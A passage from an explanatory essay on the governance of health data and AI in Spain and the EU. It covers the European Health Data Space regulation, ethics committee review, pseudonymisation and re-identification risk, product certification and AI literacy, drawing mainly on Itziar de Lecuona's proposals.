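The European Union has since taken a different course and decided to let companies, as well as universities, apply for permits to use health data for purposes other than care, known as secondary use. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space (2025/327), which entered into force in March 2025, creates a common system for using health data in care and for secondary use, and requires each member state to set up a body that grants the permits.

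A company with a permit may use the data for health research, including developing products and training algorithms, if the aim is to benefit patients or other users. It may not use the data for advertising, to decide whom to insure or on what terms, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. It must work inside a secure computing environment, take out only results that contain no personal data, and not try to identify anyone.

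Patients may opt out of secondary use without giving a reason, but member states may override the opt-out for certain important public purposes, under strict conditions. The woman with the rare cancer could keep her file out of a company's project, but perhaps not out of every study by a public body. De Lecuona does not resolve this conflict between a patient's refusal and public purposes, so legislators have to settle it.

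The requirements take effect in stages between 2025 and 2031, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and the rules for some kinds of data, including genetic data, apply from 2031. Until then, companies have to obtain access under existing law.

The regulation comes close to a narrow ban on profit. Fees for access must be proportionate to the cost of providing the data, so a hospital can't auction its records. But a company may sell what it develops with them, which departs from any broad version of her proposal. *El Reglamento del Espacio Europeo de Datos de Salud*, Escapa Castro's presentation on the national implications, lists the competitiveness of Europe's digital industry and the "data economy" among the aims, along with strategic independence in health. De Lecuona would welcome the independence,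 but the regulation does not require the secure environments to run on publicly owned computers. Amazon hosted Radar COVID, although the app's contract required storage within the European Union.

De Lecuona does not appear to have published an assessment of the regulation, or a statement on technology companies between 2024 and 2026 like the one she made in 2020. The trade in personal data is still listed among her lines of work, so she is probably still interested in the question.

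A current project in Spain shows how hard it would be to apply her ban. According to Telefónica's *Evidenze is promoting a Data Space for clinical research*, the Spanish telecommunications company is supplying the platform on which Evidenze, a firm whose services include managing clinical trials, will share data for research. Two planned uses concern how well cancer medicines work and how safe they are. Using a Spanish supplier reduces dependence on US companies, but Telefónica is still a business. If the ban covered only the sale of records, Telefónica could still charge for the platform. A broader ban might make the project unlawful even if it showed that a cancer drug was harming patients.

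## Who should review AI systems in health, and what do they and the public need to know?

De Lecuona thinks most research ethics committees cannot yet examine AI projects well, because their methods still suit drug trials, where the main danger is physical harm to the patient. In a study of stored records, the danger comes from what someone learns about the patient, or from how an algorithm later affects similar people.

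### What the committees lack

De Lecuona was a member of the Hospital Clínic's committee when she wrote her 2018 article in *Gaceta Sanitaria*, a Spanish public health journal. She describes reviewers whose work falls between altruism and a profession, and who hurriedly approve complex projects after superficial analysis. Reviewers need to know who else wants the data, because a detail that means nothing to the lead researcher may be valuable to the sponsor, which could be a bank or a food company.

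Her main remedy in 2018 was to bring in data scientists. They can judge whether a method of disguising identities works and tell their colleagues when an apparent ethical problem is really a technical one. She expected members to develop a common language, but didn't expect each of them to know everything.

The pandemic made the shortage worse. In her 2020 article, de Lecuona wrote that committees were working at full capacity, that their offices lacked staff and equipment, and that AI research was too new for them to have earlier cases as a guide. She called the whole review model ineffective.

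De Lecuona's account is first-hand testimony, and she does not count the committees without a data scientist or the projects that a better committee would have stopped. Her complaint about guidance has some independent support. Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research*, analysed 263 publications and found that only 13% made specific recommendations for ethics committees, and just five based such recommendations on empirical work. Committees therefore had little guidance, though these figures do not measure how well they decided.

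### Consent without anonymity

De Lecuona's second complaint is that the usual consent forms assume that data are anonymous and will stay so. In 2018 she concluded that approval should not rest on consent and anonymity alone. In her view, researchers should tell participants about the risk of re-identification, which should always be small, and hospitals should link databases on their own premises. She also suggested that groups including lay people could follow what happens to the data after approval.

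Spanish law already relies less on consent than her criticism might suggest. Since 2018 it has let health researchers use pseudonymised records without new consent if the research team is separate from the people who hold the key linking records to patients, and if an ethics committee reports on the project first. The committee's report partly replaces the patient's consent in these studies, so the committee's lack of expertise matters more.

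### Why she would drop the word "anonymisation"

Anonymisation means altering data so that nobody can link them to a person again. In the 2020 guidelines, de Lecuona reports that project documents and patient leaflets often mistakenly promise anonymised data when the researchers plan only to pseudonymise them. The hospital then keeps a key that can link the data to a patient's name, but a patient who reads such a leaflet believes that nobody can make that link.

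In the article of the same year, she recommends abandoning the concept of anonymisation and requiring pseudonymisation by default. The guidelines are milder, advising committees to avoid the word in general but still listing anonymised data among the possibilities to check.

Her evidence is a 2000 working paper by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex together singled out 87% of people in the United States. De Lecuona writes only of a very high percentage. In 2006 Philippe Golle repeated the calculation and got 61% from the 1990 census, which Sweeney had used, and 63% from the 2000 census.

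The share depends heavily on the size of the postcode. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex. In a postcode with 10,000 residents, about 84% would have a unique combination. In one with 40,000, only about half would. So neither US figure applies directly to Spain, but even the lower one is far too high to promise anonymity.

A unique combination identifies a person only when somebody matches it to a list of names. Sweeney did this with a voter roll and found the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts.

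De Lecuona's remedy also has this problem, because replacing a name with a code leaves the postcode, birth date and sex in the record. A hospital that pseudonymises by default must also make such details less precise, for instance by giving age in years instead of a birth date and a health district instead of a postcode. De Lecuona asks project leaders to demonstrate that nobody can attribute the data to a person, which would require this step, but asking for pseudonymisation alone does not guarantee it.

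The EU Court of Justice complicated the terminology further in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could link the codes to people. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Much depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which had to tell people, when collecting their comments, that Deloitte might receive them.

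The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. So a file that is personal data in the hospital may fall outside the GDPR when held by a company that cannot identify anyone. De Lecuona's advice still holds for the leaflet, where "we will replace your name with a code and keep the key" is more honest than "anonymous". But to answer the legal question, a committee has to ask who could identify the patient, and with what other data, whichever word the leaflet uses.

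### The 2020 guidelines

More than 30 people contributed to the guidelines, including doctors, lawyers, hospital committee members and the AI researcher Ramon López de Mántaras. The checks cover five matters:

- Purpose: whether the project states a specific aim for the data, as well as passing the usual tests of sound science and social value.
- Data: beyond the basic questions about access and storage, whether the data will leave the European Union or go to a commercial cloud. The committee should see a written plan for managing them and, where the GDPR requires one, an assessment of the risks, which the project leaders must keep up to date.
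- Algorithm: whether people can understand how it reaches a result, and whether participants know of their right not to be subject to an automated decision.
- Partners: who is legally responsible for the data, what the contracts say, and how the partners may use the hospital's name.
- Benefit: whether the results will help patients or add to knowledge.

De Lecuona is most specific about data. She criticises researchers who collect personal information through free online survey services that make money from it, and regards this as a breach of scientific integrity as well as a privacy problem. She is much less specific about the algorithm. The 2020 article adds that committees should look for bias and insist on human responsibility, but neither text specifies how accurate a system should be or what committees should compare it with.

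She wants an expert on each technology in a project to take part in the committee's deliberations, as a member or an adviser. These experts include specialists in AI, data science, pseudonymisation and health apps. Committees also need a data protection officer, the independent adviser on data protection whom the GDPR requires many organisations to appoint. Spanish law has required such an officer, or another expert on the GDPR, on committees that review research using personal data.

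De Lecuona complains that some institutions have added the officer to their committees without respecting the post's independence. Even a conscientious officer may be in an awkward position, having advised the hospital on the plan that the committee must judge. The law allows committees to include another expert instead, which could avoid this problem.

### An invented example

Suppose that a start-up has built an app that asks people about their symptoms and tells them to stay at home, see a family doctor or go to an emergency department. It asks a hospital to validate the app on 40,000 emergency records, and offers a year's free use in return. (The company, the hospital and the figures are invented.)

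The committee first considers the purpose of "validation", which could be to test whether the app recognises serious illness or to market it using a famous hospital's name. The company should write down the question and what would count as failure before it sees any results. If it also wants to train its next product on the records, it needs to justify that purpose separately.

The company has requested dates of birth, full postcodes and doctors' notes. Ages would be enough instead of dates of birth, and health districts instead of postcodes. The notes may contain names or unusual family details, so hospital staff should extract the symptoms themselves. They should also keep the key that links the data to patients and run the app on the hospital's computers, so that no patient record needs to leave the building.

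The committee then reviews the algorithm, asking how many seriously ill patients the app would have sent home and whether the number differs by age or sex. A data scientist would notice a deeper problem. Everyone in the records went to hospital, so the study can't show what happens to people with similar symptoms who stayed at home. A doctor's notes also differ from what a frightened person types into a phone. A lawyer who checked only consent and confidentiality could easily miss these problems.

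The contract with the partners should state who is responsible for the data, forbid re-identification and set a date for deleting any copies. A committee member who owns shares in the start-up, or whose brother runs it, should leave the room. The company may mention the hospital only if it publishes the full results.

The app might bring a modest benefit by sparing some people a journey and getting others to hospital in time, but a free year may mainly make the hospital dependent on it. A committee could reasonably approve the smaller study and require a clear statement that the study does not show whether the app is safe for people at home.

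### The product that never reaches a committee

If the start-up then sells the finished app to a second hospital, nobody there has to ask an ethics committee, because nobody is doing research. De Lecuona explained in 2020 that legislators set up the committees to assess research, not innovation in health. Committees receive some innovation projects because developers need to test them on personal data, but the second hospital may have nothing left to test.

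She therefore proposes innovation ethics committees. They could be new and fairly centralised, or the state could authorise a few existing committees to do the work. Each would share a member with the research committee so that information passes between them.

In 2015, Google DeepMind received 1.6 million identifiable patient records from the National Health Service without patients' consent or ethics review, as Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics review of big data research*. The hospital trust that shared the records wanted to test an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. Ferretti and colleagues call the transfer legal, but the UK's Information Commissioner ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law.

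Products on sale do face other checks. Medical software needs a CE mark, which shows it meets European safety rules, and an outside body must assess any software above the lowest risk class. In Spain, the Ministry of Health's *AI Strategy for the National Health System* includes a July 2025 inventory of 155 algorithms in the regional health services, of which 81 were commercial and 56 were developed in-house. As a further check, the ministry plans a national catalogue and a quality mark, the SNS Seal, with public criteria.

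Assessors will examine clinical effectiveness, testing on representative groups of patients, data protection, ease of use, monitoring and cost. This would supply much of what de Lecuona's guidelines lack on the algorithm. (The ministry's privacy criteria still include "anonymisation".)

But the regions may buy and use a product without the seal. The regional AI offices that analyse new tools also coordinate their deployment, so they are not as independent of the project as de Lecuona expects an ethics committee to be. The strategy fills a good part of the technical gap, but it does not give an independent body the power to reject a product. A region could partly address this by requiring the seal in its own tenders and sending the riskiest purchases to an ethics committee.

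### Other ways to organise review

Ferretti and colleagues agree with de Lecuona about technical experts and training. They would also extend review to research with anonymised data, because a study can harm a group without identifying any of its members. For example, it might reveal a pattern of illness in a minority, which insurers or employers could then hold against every member of that minority. This is a weakness in de Lecuona's emphasis on re-identification. She tells committees to look for hidden discrimination, but the techniques she discusses most would not prevent it.

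They also suggest that a committee could review a finished study and decide whether its findings should be released. De Lecuona wants committees to monitor projects through to publication, but she doesn't give them a veto over results. That seems wise, since a committee with a veto could suppress an unwelcome finding. Ferretti and colleagues would include patients and affected communities in the decision itself. De Lecuona also asks for public engagement, but her guidelines give most of the new seats to experts.

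Another of their options, a specialised "data review board" alongside the ordinary committee, resembles her innovation committee. They concede that overlapping bodies can duplicate work and make it unclear who is responsible. Her two committees would share a member, which might reduce the duplication, but someone still has to decide which committee has final authority.

Data access committees have a narrower task. They control access to existing data collections and check whether each new use fits the original consent and approval. They therefore see later uses that an ethics committee may never hear about, because it usually decides once, before the project starts. In the invented example, a data access committee would probably catch the plan to train a second product. It would be less likely to notice that the records omit everyone who stayed at home, and it would have no role when the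 second hospital bought the app.

### Would more review delay useful work?

De Lecuona's guidelines could slow research, because they add documents to read and experts to consult for review committees that she already describes as overloaded. Ferretti and colleagues note that many reviewers are unpaid volunteers and that a long wait can reduce or destroy a study's scientific value. De Lecuona has to take such delays seriously because she regards leaving useful data unused as a harm.

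De Lecuona proposes that research centres pay for more staff and that innovation committees take over part of the reviewing. Money will help only if there are suitable people to hire, and experts in medical AI are scarce. Many of them work for the companies or research groups whose projects need review.

Ethical review can be quick. In March 2020, the British RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments obtained ethical approval and enrolled its first patient within nine days of drafting its protocol. An ordinary hospital could not match that for every project, because the trial had priority over almost everything else during a national emergency. Still, its speed suggests that much of the usual delay is time spent waiting.

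The level of review should probably depend on the project's risk. One qualified reviewer could clear a small study of coded records on a hospital's own computers within days, while the full committee would review an app that tells sick people to stay at home. De Lecuona asks for each project to be judged individually but does not set out such a fast track.

### Who needs digital literacy?

De Lecuona uses "digital literacy" to mean the knowledge people need to understand what digital systems do with their data and how they affect decisions about them. In 2020 she wanted it taught from school onwards and urged legislators to implement the right to digital education in Spain's 2018 data protection law. She warned that people without this knowledge will let others decide for them while believing the decisions are their own.

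De Lecuona also wants digital literacy for everyone who makes decisions in health research and innovation, and she says ethics committees should teach it to their own members and to the researchers who apply to them. She reports that the Council of Europe's guidelines add AI developers to those who need it. *Los comités de ética de la investigación (CEI)*, a later summary of her guidelines, still describes the committees' own digital literacy as an urgent need.

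De Lecuona does not provide a syllabus, and each group needs to learn different things. Patients should know that a coded record can still identify them and that they can ask who uses it. Clinicians need to recognise when a score is unreliable for a particular patient. Engineers may understand error rates but not why a diagnosis is confidential. Researchers should be able to tell pseudonymised from anonymised data before they write the information leaflet for participants.

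De Lecuona wrote the prologue to the 2025 book on algorithmic governance by Subías Beltrán, a data scientist who had contributed to the guidelines. In the book, Subías Beltrán argues that many people do not know how AI can affect their rights to privacy, autonomy and equal treatment, and calls for education and public debate.

Education has limits as a safeguard. A patient who fully understands a symptom app still has no say in whether the hospital buys it. The Council of Europe makes a similar point in its guidelines on big data, warning institutions not to leave protection to individual control.

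### What the law requires, and whether training works

The AI Act first required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. This duty applied from February 2025, and the Ministry of Health cites it as one reason for training health workers. Since an amendment took effect in July 2026, the law still calls for efforts to promote AI literacy, but hospitals no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level. The separate duty to put trained people in charge of high-risk systems remains, though lawmakers have postponed it.

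Even the original duty covered only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf. It did not cover patients or schoolchildren, and it probably did not cover committee members who review a system without using it.

There is little evidence that training changes decisions. In the Pakistani trial, bad advice misled doctors even though they had taken an AI course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

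In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might. If this carries over to hospitals, clinicians and committee members should practise on cases where the system is wrong, rather than only attend a lecture on the AI Act.
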